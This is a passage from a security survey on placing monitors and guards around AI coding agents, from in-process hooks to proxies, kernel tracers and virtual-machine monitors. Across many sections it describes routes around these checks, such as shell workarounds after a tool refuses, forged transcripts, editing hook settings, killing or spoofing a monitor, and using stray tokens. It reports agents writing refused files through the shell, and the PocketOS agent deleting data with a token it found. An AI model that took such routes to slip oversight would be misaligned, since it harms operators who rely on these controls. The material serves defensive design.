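Suppose the coding agent starts a background script that is meant to test the repair for an hour and then delete the storage volume it used, but the script specifies the wrong volume. A hook on the shell checks the command that starts the script and allows it because the command looks harmless. When the script sends the deletion request an hour later, the hook doesn't run because the agent makes no tool call. A more careful guard could read the script first, but it would have to work out what arbitrary code will do.

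Coverage can also change with each new version of the agent, so any guarantee needs establishing again after an update, as *Kairos* points out.

### The "Ring-0 by Default" experiments

The October 2026 study *Ring-0 by Default*, whose title refers to a processor's most privileged mode, tested how such checks behave in products developers use. The researchers looked in coding agents for counterparts to 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. They judged 65 to be missing and only 11 to work much as they do in an operating system. They then ran thirteen experiments on 25 of the mechanisms, prioritizing cases where the documentation didn't show whether code or only a sentence in the prompt enforced a limit.

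The experiments covered Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, each at a fixed version and in a fresh container with no internet access. In *scripted* runs, a script issued the tool calls in place of the model, to test whether the harness blocks an action regardless of what a model might do. In *real-model* runs, gpt-6.1-sol drove all three agents, and the researchers repeated each test five times. They judged results by examining the container afterwards because a tool's report can be wrong, as when one tool printed "deleted" for a command that the harness had refused.

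The agents also have different permission modes. In the most permissive, which the study calls bypass, the agent acts without asking for approval. The table shows results from the scripted runs.

| Test | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| File tool writes outside the project folder, in bypass mode | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| Shell writes to the same place, in bypass mode | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
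| Built-in fetch tool contacts an internal server | Refused | No such tool | Refused |
| Shell contacts the same server | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Agent changes its own settings file, in bypass mode | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Agent rewrites its own transcript, in bypass mode | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| Resumed session loads a forged record as a user message | Yes | Yes | Yes |

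The refusals in the table come from individual tools, and the model can usually get around them through the shell. In all five real-model runs, the model in Gemini CLI wrote the forbidden file through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had refused. The researchers had asked for the file, and no attacker was involved. In the stricter modes, Codex CLI relied on a kernel sandbox and Claude Code on an approval prompt, and neither was bypassed.

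On the network test, the model reached the internal server in five of five runs in Codex CLI and in one run in Gemini CLI. In Claude Code it never tried. The model was the same each time, so the researchers think the difference probably comes from each harness's prompts and tools. An operator who saw only the Claude Code runs might conclude that something had blocked the request, but nothing would have blocked it if the model had tried.

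Claude Code loads its hooks from the writable settings files. The experiment showed that the agent could write the file, but not whether a running session would adopt the change. Even so, the same paper's rating of hooks as tamperproof is too generous for an agent that can edit the list of hooks. The rating is fair if the threat is injected text, since a sentence in a web page can't rewrite a hook.

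A forged transcript can mislead any guard that treats the session's history as evidence. If a guard permits a deletion because the transcript shows that the user asked for it, anyone who can write to the transcript can forge the request. When a session resumed, the three agents accepted a correctly formatted forgery in all 24 attempts. Gemini CLI stopped the agent from rewriting its transcript because a filter blocked a certain kind of shell syntax. The filter was not designed to protect the file.

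A guard may also hold secrets, such as a password for its own server. Programs often keep these in environment variables, which are settings passed to a process when it starts. Under all three harnesses, a process could read the environment variables of another process run by the same user. When the researchers asked the real model to read such a secret, it revealed the value in 9 of 15 runs. In Gemini CLI it masked the value every time, which the researchers attribute to the model's behavior, not to any barrier in the harness.

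Stopping an action after approving it was also unreliable. Codex CLI stopped the right process, but Gemini CLI offered no way to stop one, and Claude Code's stop function reported success in every run while the process kept running. A guard that relies on a function like Claude Code's to halt a wrongly approved action may log a stop that never happened.

Two of the agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, can ask a language model to review actions before they run. The researchers tested both with five kinds of reviewer failure: a malformed reply, an empty reply, a server error, a dropped connection, and no reply for 100 seconds. In all 10 combinations, the agent blocked the action after 1 to 3 minutes of retries. Blocking is the cautious response, but it won't suit every task.

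When the reviewers were working normally, the one in Codex CLI approved all 30 harmless actions and the one in Claude Code approved 14 of 15. In its one refusal, Claude Code's reviewer described an action on a test file as "irreversible local destruction" and told the agent it could try another tool. This was poor advice, because refusing an action in one tool does little to stop the agent from taking it with another. Each review in Claude Code used 30,000 to 180,000 input tokens (the word fragments a model reads), compared with about 6,000 in Codex CLI.

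Both reviewers read the text of the action they are judging, which the agent wrote. The one in Codex CLI also reads the agent's justification and the output of earlier tools, and it stores its verdict in a file that the agent can write to. The researchers didn't try to craft text that would get a harmful action approved, so their results show that the reviewers fail safely when they break down but don't show whether they resist deception. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes a related weakness in the agents it studied, where tools that run one after another leave their results in the same model context with no deliberate isolation between them.

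The experiments used one model and non-interactive sessions, and the software tested may have changed since. Five successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 57 per cent. The study measured whether barriers existed and gives no figures for how often an attacker would succeed.

Still, none of these weaknesses required the agent to access the guard's memory. They came from other tools, files, and actions allowed to any process under the same user account, so moving the guard into its own process under that account would not have fixed any of them.

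### One wrapper for 14 frameworks

AEGIS, published in March 2026, splits the guard in two. The part inside the agent's process intercepts the model's reply, pauses the agent and sends the proposed call to a *gateway*, a separate program that decides whether to allow it. The interception works with nine Python frameworks, four for JavaScript or TypeScript, and one for Go. The gateway extracts all text from the call's arguments, however deeply nested, compares it with 22 patterns typical of known attacks, and then applies the operator's own rules. The riskiest calls wait up to five minutes for a person to decide.

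Yuan and colleagues tested AEGIS on 48 attacks they had assembled, and it blocked all of them. It also wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2 per cent). All six were ordinary database queries containing an "or" condition, which resembles a common database attack.

The attacks came from published techniques that the patterns also cover, so a perfect score is little evidence that the patterns would catch new ones. Even if the 48 had been a random sample of real attacks, the result would be compatible with a miss rate of up to about 6 per cent. At that rate, *m* in the earlier formula would be 0.06, several times the value in the worked example.

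The paper reports no test of tampering. Its threat model assumes that both halves of AEGIS are trustworthy and excludes any call that bypasses the wrapper. AEGIS signs its log and links the entries cryptographically, so an auditor can detect later changes to them, but the log has no entry for a call that never reached the wrapper.

Python lets any code in a process replace a function while the program is running. The wrapper installs itself this way, and a plug-in in the same process could remove it the same way. A shell command has its own memory, so to remove the wrapper it would normally have to change a file that the agent's program loads the next time it starts. A developer's account can usually write to such files.

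Palumbo and colleagues assume that the agent does not tamper with the guard. They trust the code that intercepts actions, and their guarantee does not cover policies that let the agent change the policy or the state of the process. The operator must therefore write rules that forbid such changes, and the guard has to detect every command that would make one. This is manageable for a file tool, because the call includes the path to be written, but much harder for a shell, where a program can assemble the path as it runs.

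### Protecting part of an address space

A guard can share an address space with untrusted code and still be protected from it. Researchers have done this by rewriting the program, using processor features, or using a hypervisor.

An *inlined reference monitor* is a set of checks inserted throughout the program it monitors. Erlingsson and Schneider built two prototypes, one for Intel processors and one for Java, that insert a check before each instruction of a program. They express the rule to be enforced as a *security automaton*, a set of states with permitted moves between them. Suppose the program must not send messages after it has read a file. The automaton moves to a second state when the program reads a file, and that state has no permitted move for sending, so an attempt to send halts the program. To save time, the prototypes remove checks that can't apply, such as a test for sending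 before an instruction that adds two numbers.

The inserted checks are safe only if the rest of the program can't change the automaton's variables, jump past the checks, or load code that lacks them. The Intel prototype enforced this with further checks on memory writes and jumps. With that protection alone, three test programs took 1.4 to 3.6 times as long to run.

The Java prototype relied on the language's type rules, which prevent a program from reaching variables it has no right to. But the researchers had to forbid dynamic class loading, which brings in new code during a run, and reflection, which lets a program examine itself. Vanoverberghe and Piessens, in *A Caller-Side Inline Reference Monitor for an Object-Oriented Intermediate Language*, add that catching every relevant event is difficult in an object-oriented language. Python and JavaScript programs load and replace code freely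 while they run, so a harness in either language would need heavy restrictions for this kind of protection to work.

Vahldiek-Oberwagner, Elnikety and colleagues showed in *ERIM* (2018) that the processor can enforce the separation with less overhead. Some Intel processors let a program label each page (a small fixed-size block) of its memory with one of 16 *protection keys*. A register in each processor core records which keys' pages the running code may read or write. ERIM gives the guard's memory its own key and blocks access to that memory while the rest of the program runs. The program calls the guard through a *call gate*, a short piece of code that allows access, jumps straight to an approved entry point, and blocks access again when the guard finishes.

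But any code in the process can execute the instruction that changes the register. ERIM therefore scans the program and allows the instruction only where it leads directly into the guard or is followed by a check that ends the program if the label is still open. The same bytes can also occur by accident inside a longer instruction, and ERIM can rewrite those cases as equivalent code. A change to the register takes between 11 and 260 processor cycles, and 100,000 switches a second take up less than 1 per cent of the running time.

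In its basic form, ERIM protects memory but not files, so untrusted code in the process could still open the guard's rule file. Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues describe how to extend it with restrictions on system calls, but other researchers later found serious weaknesses in how ERIM guarded those calls. *Jenny* (Schrammel, Weiser and colleagues, 2022) applies different system-call filters to different parts of one process, and slowed the web server nginx by at most 5 per cent.

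*Secure In-VM Monitoring Using Hardware Virtualization* (Sharif, Lee and colleagues, 2009) addresses a stronger attacker, who controls the kernel of a virtual machine. The usual defence was to put the monitor in a second virtual machine, but each call to it then had to go through the hypervisor. The paper's system, SIM, keeps the monitor in the first virtual machine, in memory that the hypervisor protects. The monitor can read the kernel's memory directly, but the kernel cannot read or change the monitor's memory.

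Small gates are the only way into the region, and code inside the virtual machine can't rewrite them. A gate turns off interrupts, switches to the monitor's memory and gives the monitor its own working area. The monitor then checks the processor's record of recent jumps to confirm that the call came from the right place in the kernel. The hypervisor has approved the switch in advance, so the processor can make it without involving the hypervisor each time.

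A call to a monitor that did nothing took 0.469 microseconds in SIM and 5.055 microseconds in a separate virtual machine, almost 11 times as long. SIM saved more time per call when the monitor had work to do. An unprotected monitor took 3.5 microseconds to check a new process against a list of permitted programs, while SIM took 4.0 and the separate virtual machine took 28. When a monitor intercepted every system call, SIM slowed seven benchmarks by an average of 4.15 per cent, compared with 46.10 per cent for the separate virtual machine.

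Each technique removes something from the list of components that the operator has to trust, but a good deal remains.

| Technique | What the operator still trusts | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Hook or library wrapper | The harness, everything it loads, and the user account | Other tools and processes that can have the same effect |
| Inlined reference monitor | The rewriting tool, and the compiler's conventions or Java's type rules | Code that enters the program without checks |
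| Protection keys (ERIM) | The processor, the kernel, the program loader, ERIM's own small library, the list of entry points and the guard's code | Files and system calls, unless the operator adds filters |
| Hypervisor-protected region (SIM) | The processor, the hypervisor, a clean start of the virtual machine, and write protection for the kernel code that calls the monitor | Kernel data that an attacker has altered |

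SIM's monitor also faces a *semantic gap* between the low-level data it reads and what that data means for the task. It can't rely on the kernel to interpret the data, because an attacker may control what the kernel returns, so it has to interpret the kernel's raw data structures itself. Even a correct interpretation shows only that a process opened a certain file, not whether the developer wanted that.

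The original experiments with these techniques predate language-model agents. FORGE comes closest to an inlined monitor for an agent because it inserts a check just before each action, but it works on tool calls rather than machine instructions. No published agent monitor appears to use protection keys, and it is unclear whether anyone has placed one in a region like SIM's. Work on the underlying hardware continues, and *More Granular, Less Trust* (2026) uses an Arm processor feature to protect sensitive parts of a program even from the operating system.

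One possible reason for the gap is that ERIM and SIM mainly save time, which matters little for a guard on tool calls. SIM saves about 4.6 microseconds per call. That makes no difference to an agent that calls one tool a second, but a build command that makes 100,000 system calls would finish almost half a second sooner. Protected memory is more attractive for a monitor that checks every system call. The main reason to keep a tool-call guard inside the agent's process is access to the context, but a harness can send that context to a monitor elsewhere, as it does with AgentBouncer.

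To keep the guard in the harness but in a separate trust domain, an operator would need protected memory and would also have to remove the agent account's write access to the guard's settings and to any record the guard relies on. The shell would need a sandbox at least as strict as the guard's rules, since otherwise the agent could use the shell to do what the guard had refused.

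## Separate processes, sidecars and proxies

Running the monitor as its own process helps in the crash case and somewhat in the error case. It does little against an agent that attacks the monitor, unless the operator also removes the other ways one process can affect another.

### Two processes under one account

Suppose the company runs its monitor as a small program on the developer's machine, under the developer's account. The harness sends each tool call to the monitor through a local network port and waits for a verdict. The agent's shell can end the monitor with one command and start a copy with no rules on the same port. Unless the harness checks which program is answering, it will accept the copy's verdicts. The shell can also read the monitor's environment variables, as in the *Ring-0 by Default* tests. On some systems it can attach to the monitor as a debugger and rewrite its memory,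 in which case the process boundary no longer protects the monitor.

Traffic can bypass a proxy just as easily. Programs usually get their proxy settings from an environment variable, which they can ignore, and curl has an option for doing so. The agent could therefore write a script that contacts the hosting provider directly, and the proxy would not log the request.

### Closing the other routes

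An operator can close these routes one at a time. OpenShell, NVIDIA's system for confining agents, is a useful example because *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, also from NVIDIA, describes each control and its default setting.

The first step is to run the agent under a separate account. The monitor starts with administrator rights and launches the agent under an account that has none, so the kernel blocks the agent's attempts to kill the monitor or attach to it. OpenShell checks that the account switch worked and rejects any configuration that would run the agent as administrator. Someone building this by hand also has to make sure the agent can't gain administrator rights in other ways, such as through a rule that lets its account run administrator commands without a password, or through access to the control socket of Docker, a widely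 used container program.

The agent's account must also have no write access to the monitor's program, rules or log. The same goes for the folders that hold them, because anyone who can write to a folder can usually replace the files in it. OpenShell makes the system folders read-only and by default lets the agent write mainly to its working folder and a temporary one.

A *network namespace* can keep traffic from bypassing the proxy. It gives a group of processes their own network connections, separate from the rest of the machine's. In the design the guide describes, the agent's namespace has a single virtual cable, which leads to the proxy, so even a program that ignores the proxy variable can reach only the proxy.

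Linux lets a process permanently restrict which files it can open, using *Landlock*, and which system calls it can make, using *seccomp*. Every program the process starts inherits both restrictions, so a script that the agent writes later is as restricted as the shell that runs it. OpenShell's seccomp filter blocks the calls that read or change another process's memory, enter another namespace or mount a file system.

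The launcher must take these steps in order. It sets up the network first, because that needs administrator rights, then switches accounts, applies Landlock and adds the final seccomp filter. If it applied Landlock before switching accounts, it might be unable to read the system's list of accounts, which it needs for the switch.

If the kernel doesn't support Landlock, or OpenShell can't open one of the listed paths, OpenShell by default runs the agent without the file limits and logs a serious warning. An operator who needs those limits has to choose the setting that stops the agent from starting in that case.

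Before these steps, an agent with full privileges could reach the monitor with one command. Now it needs a kernel flaw or a configuration mistake, so *s* in the earlier formula falls, for that case, from nearly 1 to the chance of finding one. The crash case improves much less because the two processes still share a kernel, a disk, a power supply and a limited amount of memory.

### Five positions outside the harness

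A separate monitor can watch the agent from several positions, and each gives it different evidence.

| Position | What it can observe | What it misses | What it shares with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sidecar | The traffic that the operator routes through it | Changes to local files, and traffic that takes another route | The machine and kernel, and often the network settings |
| Tool-call proxy | The name, arguments and result of each call to a declared tool | What a program does after a tool has started it | The machine, if it runs locally, and text an attacker may have written |
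| Network proxy | The destination of each connection, and the full request if it decrypts the traffic | Changes to local files, and the reason for a request | The machine, if it runs locally, and the network |
| Model gateway | Prompts, replies and the tool calls that the model proposes | The effects of a script, and anything the harness does without asking the model | Often no hardware, but all its evidence comes from the agent's side |
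| Kernel-level observer | Process starts, file access and connections by any program, if it tracks them | The content of encrypted requests, and what the user wanted | The kernel |

The word *sidecar* describes where a monitor runs, and a sidecar can act as any of the proxies in the table. In Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines, a sidecar is a second container in the agent's *pod*, a group of containers that run together. Containers in a pod share one network namespace, so the agent can reach the network without going through the sidecar. The operator has to add firewall rules that redirect the agent's traffic to the sidecar, and an agent with permission to change network settings could delete those rules.

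A *model gateway* sits between the harness and the language model. It can read the whole conversation and withhold a reply that contains a dangerous tool call. If the model asks the shell to run the project's cleanup script, the gateway can read the request and, later, the script's output. But if the script came with the repository and the model never opened it, its contents never pass through the gateway. The gateway then can't distinguish a script that deletes a storage volume from one that deletes temporary files if both print "done".

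The gateway also depends on the harness to report events accurately. A compromised harness could send the model a harmless conversation while it runs other commands. A network proxy, by contrast, handles the real request but has no information about why the agent made it.

### A tool-call proxy built as a reference monitor

*Causality Laundering* describes the Agentic Reference Monitor, a proxy between the agent and its tool servers that checks tool calls. It uses the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Each call goes through four layers of checks: fixed limits such as a list of protected paths, the origin of the data in the call, limits derived from the tool's description, and the operator's own rules. Any layer can refuse the call. The checks use no language model and took under a millisecond in the tests.

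Mohammad Hossein Chinaei, who wrote the paper, claims that the proxy has all three of Anderson's properties. Chinaei argues that mediation is complete because the proxy is the only path between the agent and its tools, but adds that this depends on the operator routing every call through the proxy, and is "not a property that code alone can guarantee". The threat model also assumes that the agent affects the outside world only through tool calls.

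That assumption holds less well for a coding agent. The proxy treats a tool that runs code as privileged and can refuse a call to it. But if it allows the call, the program's own file operations and network requests don't pass through the proxy, because they aren't tool calls. The proxy therefore provides complete mediation only for tool calls, not for everything the program does on the machine.

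The argument for tamper resistance is weaker. Chinaei points out that the monitor runs in a separate process from the language model, but most language models run on their provider's servers, so this is true of almost any monitor. An operator needs to know whether the agent's shell can kill the proxy or change its files, and that depends on the hardening steps above. The threat model excludes this problem by assuming that the attacker can't modify the monitor.

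The case for verifiability is better. Chinaei counts about 910 lines of Python, although the module sizes listed in the paper add up to about 1,260. Either way, one person could read the code in a day. But the trusted computing base is much larger, since it includes the Python interpreter, a graph library and the operating system.

The most original part of the design accounts for what an agent can learn from a refusal. Suppose an attacker injects text instructing the agent to read a protected password file, and the monitor blocks the attempt. The agent now knows the file exists and can send that fact to the attacker in an ordinary email. The monitor therefore records each refusal and treats the next tool call as possibly influenced by it. In a test, it blocked the email, while a simpler version that only checked whether data had appeared earlier let it through. The full version also did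 better than the simpler one in the two other scenarios.

Chinaei built all three scenarios by hand and reports no false-alarm rate, which could be high. If an agent tried a forbidden path by mistake and then made a harmless call, the rule would block that call. Read literally, the published algorithm would then count that block as a new refusal and stop the following call too. The rule also misses an attack that waits a few calls before sending anything.

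### Giving the proxy the only key

Even if an operator can't force all traffic through a proxy, the proxy can still be unavoidable for one service. The operator does this by giving the proxy sole custody of the credential for that service. For the coding agent and its hosting provider, it would work as follows:

1. The company creates a new token, stores it only in the proxy, and cancels every older one.
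2. The agent's machine holds a placeholder, which is a string with no authority.
3. The agent sends its request, with the placeholder in it, to the proxy.
4. The proxy decrypts the request and checks it against the rules.
5. If the rules allow the request, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token and forwards it.

An agent that bypasses the proxy has only a placeholder credential to send, so the provider rejects its request. This protection doesn't depend on the agent's honesty or on the firewall, and it covers every program on the agent's machine, including scripts that no tool-call monitor has checked.

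Keeping the token in the proxy controls who can make a request, but the proxy's rules still have to decide which requests are acceptable. If the rules allow everything sent to the hosting provider, the proxy will add a valid token to a request to delete the live database. Rules based on a request's method and address may not be enough. Services that use the query language GraphQL can receive every operation at one address, with the operation named in the request body, so the proxy has to read the body to tell a deletion from a query.

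The arrangement fails if the agent has another key. Old tokens turn up in configuration files, repository histories and build logs, and the PocketOS agent used one that it found on the user's machine. NVIDIA describes the same failure for access to language models. OpenShell sends model requests through an internal address and adds the provider's key outside the sandbox. If an operator also allows connections to the provider's public address, an agent with a stolen key can call the provider directly. Keeping keys out of the agent's reach or blocking that address prevents this.

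A second way to delete the volume is harder to notice. Many companies have an automated job that deploys new code using its own production token. If the agent can push code that this job runs, that code can delete the volume. Only an ordinary upload to the code repository passes through the proxy, and the provider receives a valid request from a trusted machine. To prevent this, the company would have to narrow the token's permissions or require a person to approve changes to the code the job runs.

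Keeping credentials in the proxy also has drawbacks. The proxy can insert a credential only if it decrypts the traffic, so the programs on the agent's machine must trust the proxy's certificate. Some services require a certificate from the client. OpenShell's operator has to turn off decryption for those services, and the proxy then can't inspect the traffic or insert credentials. A proxy that holds every credential is also a tempting target, which makes it more important to keep it outside the agent's trust domain.

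### How OpenShell moved its supervisor

In OpenShell, the *supervisor* checks requests, decides whether to allow them, and handles credentials. NVIDIA's documentation covers two designs that place the supervisor differently. In the earlier design, described in *How OpenShell Works*, the supervisor runs inside each sandbox and starts the agent as a restricted child process.

NVIDIA's *Kubernetes Sandbox Topology* shows a drawback of running the supervisor in the same container as the agent. The supervisor needs some administrator privileges, for example to set up networks and inspect other processes, and Kubernetes has to grant them to the shared container. The supervisor drops these privileges before it starts the agent, so the agent starts without them. But an agent that found a way to regain privileges inside the container could use them. It would have much less to gain in a container that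 was never granted them.

NVIDIA's *Architecture* describes the newer design, in which the supervisor runs in a separate container, in a separate pod or as a process on the host. The agent's side has no administrator powers. With Docker, the agent's container has networking turned off and reaches the supervisor only through a local socket. On Kubernetes, a network rule lets the agent's side connect only to the supervisor. The supervisor confirms that this boundary is in place before the agent may start.

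Because a supervisor outside the sandbox can't tell which program made a request, a small component stays beside the agent. It identifies the program from the kernel's process records and passes the request on, but never decides whether to allow the request. It holds no provider credentials, and it can verify the supervisor's access token but can't create one. If it loses contact with the supervisor, it freezes the agent.

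The component and the agent appear to run under the same account, so the usual doubts about shared accounts apply. The damage should be limited, though, because an agent that killed the component would lose its only link to the network. An agent that took it over could lie about which program was making a request, but the supervisor would still check the destination and keep the real keys. Operators should therefore rely more on rules about destinations and operations than on rules about which program may connect.

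NVIDIA also advertises in its product summary that the supervisor can allow a read and block a write through the same interface. Such a rule could have stopped the PocketOS deletion, but an operator may have to change several defaults first. Under the settings in the best-practices guide, the proxy refuses any destination that the operator hasn't listed. Once the operator lists the hosting provider, the proxy checks only the destination and the calling program, then relays the traffic without reading it. To block deletions, the operator has to turn on request inspection and write a rule that excludes them. The operator also has to switch the proxy from logging to blocking, because by default it logs a request that breaks a rule and still forwards it.

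NVIDIA reasonably recommends starting with logging so that wrong rules don't interrupt work. But if a company never switches from logging to blocking, its monitor will record an agent deleting the company's database without stopping it. These pages describe how NVIDIA intends its product to work and give no results from attacks on it.

### Watching from the kernel

The kernel handles every file operation and network connection, whichever program makes it. Linux's *eBPF* feature lets an administrator load small programs into the kernel that run when a chosen event happens. The kernel checks each program first and rejects any that might run forever or access memory improperly.

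*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses eBPF to track an agent's influence through processes and files. The tool marks the agent's first process, and the mark spreads by four rules. A new process inherits its parent's mark. A marked process passes the mark to any file it writes, and a marked file passes it to any process that reads it. When a marked process ends, its parent receives the mark.

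In a test of Agent-Warden, an agent started a script that wrote a temporary file and renamed it. Another script on the same machine, which the agent had not started, then read the renamed file. Langfuse, a tracing product that records the events an application's own code reports, did not record that read. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs, 30 for each combination of two versions of the tool and two machines. In one trace, it recorded a background service reading a marked file tens of seconds after the agent had finished.

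To measure the overhead, Cui and colleagues repeated a cycle of starting processes and reading, writing and renaming files 1,000 times. On a fast AMD processor, the two versions slowed the work by 0.2 and 1.1 per cent. On a slower Arm processor, both slowed it by 3.5 per cent, or about 0.3 milliseconds per cycle. The tool also increased the processor time spent in the kernel by 0.6 to 3.7 per cent. It would probably slow a real agent even less, since an agent spends much of its time waiting for the model.

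Agent-Warden only records events, and blocking is future work. It doesn't follow data through network connections, pipes between programs, or files that a program maps into its memory. It also misses *io_uring*, a Linux interface that lets programs queue file operations. OpenShell's seccomp filter blocks io_uring, so using both on one machine would close that gap.

The marks can also spread too far. A parent process receives its child's mark even if it never used the child's output, and on a busy machine one widely read file could mark many unrelated programs. Marks disappear when the machine restarts or when the kernel runs short of memory and drops its record of a file.

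An observer in the kernel is better protected than a monitor process under the developer's login, because an ordinary account cannot tamper with it. But it shares the kernel with the agent's commands. Cui and colleagues assume that the kernel and the privileged program that loads Agent-Warden are sound, so an agent that gained control of either could stop Agent-Warden from observing its actions.

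### Programs the agent writes for itself

A check on declared tools covers little if the agent can write its own programs and start them with one shell call. Errico (2026) concedes much of this in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, a specification for systems that check agents' actions before they take effect. Errico compares four designs, including a *gateway*, which is a tool-call proxy like Chinaei's.

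| Design | Resistance to bypass | Grasp of what an action means | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway in front of tool servers | High | High | Shell commands, direct web requests, raw database connections, local files |
| Code inside the agent's program | Medium | Very high | Calls through code that nobody has instrumented |
| Kernel monitor using eBPF | Very high | Low | Encrypted content, the user's request |
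| Hook supplied by the agent's vendor | Depends on the vendor | Depends on the vendor | Whatever the vendor's hook leaves out |

The ratings are Errico's judgements, and the specification reports no measurements to support them. The gateway's "high" rating is justified only if the network sends all tool traffic through it. The rating would be much lower if the agent had a shell and an open internet connection.

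The AARM specification requires a compliant system to judge actions in the context of the session, so a kernel monitor can't comply by itself. A gateway can comply even though it doesn't cover shell commands, so a buyer of a gateway labeled "AARM-compliant" still has to ask whether anything monitors the scripts the agent runs.

One reply to the objection is to remove the shell. An assistant that only reads mail and books meetings can work entirely through declared tools, so a tool-call proxy can mediate everything it does. A coding agent can't work that way, because running newly written programs is most of its job.

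Another approach is to put the check where the effect happens, so that it applies no matter which program causes the effect. NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack*, published in August 2026, defines the security boundary by the paths to an effect that the agent can't bypass. It also argues that a harness is a poor place for a guarantee, since developers build harnesses to be modified. NVIDIA sells a product in this area, but the argument matches the evidence on guards inside the process. In the earlier example of a background script that deletes the wrong storage volume, the deletion bypasses the shell hook. If only a proxy holds the token, the request has to go through the proxy, which applies the same rule as to any other request. The proxy still can't distinguish the wrong volume from the right one unless the rule names the volumes that the agent may delete.

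Errico's own reply is to combine designs, with a gateway or code inside the agent to interpret actions and a kernel monitor to catch what they miss. How well this works depends on how well the two sets of records can be matched. A kernel event doesn't include which tool call caused it, and Cui and colleagues leave that matching to future work. AgentBouncer makes the matching possible by having the harness report each call, but the operator has to trust those reports.

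Some harm gets past all of these designs. Suppose a script that the agent wrote deletes a week of unsaved changes from the project folder. The tool-call proxy approved the command that started the script, and the network proxy received no traffic. Landlock allowed the deletion because the agent needs to change files in that folder. Agent-Warden would record that the script ran, but it doesn't track file deletions. A recent copy of the folder, stored where the agent can't write, would help more here than another monitor.

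## Monitors at the boundary of a virtual machine

Agent-Warden shares a kernel with the commands it watches, so an agent that takes over that kernel can stop it from detecting what the agent does. An operator can avoid this by running the agent in a virtual machine and the monitor on the host, behind the hypervisor. But the monitor then has a poorer view of the agent's work, and this setup gives no protection if the operator has left the agent another way out of the virtual machine.

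### Livewire and the trade-off of 2003

An intruder can defeat a monitor by attack, which means tampering with it, or by evasion, which means disguising harmful activity as normal. Garfinkel and Rosenblum pointed out in *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* (2003) that designers usually had to give up some protection against one to gain protection against the other. A monitor inside the host can examine processes, files and logs, which makes evasion hard, but an intruder who gains control of the host can switch the monitor off or feed it false data. A monitor on the network keeps working after the host is compromised, but it can examine only traffic, which an intruder can shape to hide activity on the host.

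Their solution was to examine a running virtual machine from the outside. They built a prototype, Livewire, that ran on the host beside a modified copy of the hypervisor VMware Workstation. It relied on three things a hypervisor can do:

- **Isolation.** Software in the virtual machine can't read or change software outside it, so an intruder who controls the guest (the system inside the virtual machine) still can't edit the monitor.
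- **Inspection.** The hypervisor can read all the guest's memory, processor registers and device settings, so the guest has no private place to hide data.
- **Interposition.** The hypervisor already steps in when the guest performs certain privileged operations. Livewire added hooks at these points, so that it could pause the guest when something tried to change protected memory and decide whether to let it continue.

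One of Livewire's six checks, the "lie detector", used inspection to catch hidden processes. It read the list of running processes from the guest's memory, then logged in to the guest and requested the same list with an ordinary command. If a process appeared only in the first list, someone had probably altered the guest to conceal it. Another check used interposition to make sensitive parts of the guest's kernel read-only.

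Garfinkel and Rosenblum tested Livewire against publicly available attack tools. It stopped every kernel backdoor among them from installing, and its lie detector worked well against tools that hid processes. The results show that the design works, but they give little idea of how well it would work against an intruder who knew about Livewire, because nobody had adapted the tools to evade it.

The case for isolation depends on the hypervisor being simpler than an operating system. Some hypervisors of the time had only about 30,000 lines of code because they didn't include a file system or network software. Adding code for the monitor reduces this advantage, so Livewire reused existing hypervisor functions where possible.

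### The semantic gap

Livewire could read every byte of the guest's memory, but it had to work out what the bytes represented. To check that a login program was unaltered, for example, it had to determine where the kernel had put the program's code and which parts the kernel had moved to disk. A monitor outside the virtual machine has access to raw memory and registers, but it needs information about variables, files and processes. *A Survey on Hypervisor-Based Monitoring* (Bauman, Ayoade and Lin, 2015) treats this semantic gap as the fundamental difficulty of monitoring from outside.

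Livewire interpreted the guest's memory with a library adapted from a tool for analysing crashed Linux systems. The library used debugging information from the guest's kernel to find out how that kernel arranges its data, so each kind of guest needed a matching library. An intruder could exploit the library's dependence on this information. For example, a kernel looks up the code for each system call in a table. The intruder could build a second, altered table, point the kernel to it and leave the original in place. A monitor that checked the original would find nothing wrong. Livewire locked some of the memory and registers that an intruder would need to change for such an attack, but it left many other kernel structures unlocked because they have to change during normal operation.

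Data from the guest could also harm the monitor directly. If the intruder made a list in the kernel circular, a program reading it might never finish. Livewire therefore ran the library as a separate process with few privileges, which the rest of the monitor could kill and restart.

Bauman and colleagues describe any monitor as a function M(S, P), which compares the state S of the system with a policy P and returns a verdict. An intruder on the monitor's machine can falsify S, rewrite P or disable M. Moving the monitor outside the virtual machine protects P and M. S still comes from a machine that the intruder may control, but if the monitor reads S from raw memory, the intruder cannot falsify it by doctoring logs or commands.

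As with SIM, even a perfect reading of the kernel doesn't show whether the developer wanted an action. The gap between raw memory and named files is easier to narrow. If the host supplies the virtual machine's files and handles its network traffic, the monitor receives named files and readable web requests, so it doesn't have to reconstruct them from memory.

### How Kairos holds an action back

*Kairos*, published in October 2026, describes a monitor of this kind. The agent runs unmodified in a *microVM*, a virtual machine with only a few simulated devices, and affects the outside world through three channels.

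The first channel carries files. The project folder stays on the host, which presents it to the agent as two layers combined into one view. The lower layer is the original folder, which the agent can't write to, and the upper layer holds every change the agent makes. The agent sees its changes as though they had taken effect, but the original stays the same until the monitor merges them. The second channel is the network, where a firewall rule sends all outgoing traffic to a decrypting proxy on the host. The third is the agent's terminal, which brings in the task and returns the answer.

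The monitor receives the same file operations and requests whether the agent uses a tool call, a shell command or a script it wrote. It does not cover the microVM's system disk, which holds temporary files and the agent's tools and credentials, so an operator who wants to keep a production token from the agent would have to add that protection separately.

A monitor that can only allow or refuse has to decide as soon as the agent proposes an action. Kairos can also *defer*, which means holding the action back while the agent carries on working. It applies three checks in order:

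1. If one of the operator's rules forbids the action, the monitor refuses it.
2. The monitor looks at the values that steer the action, such as a destination, a recipient or a command. Each of them must have come from a source the operator trusts.
3. It compares the data in the action with the destination. Any sensitive data must be data that the operator allows that destination to receive.

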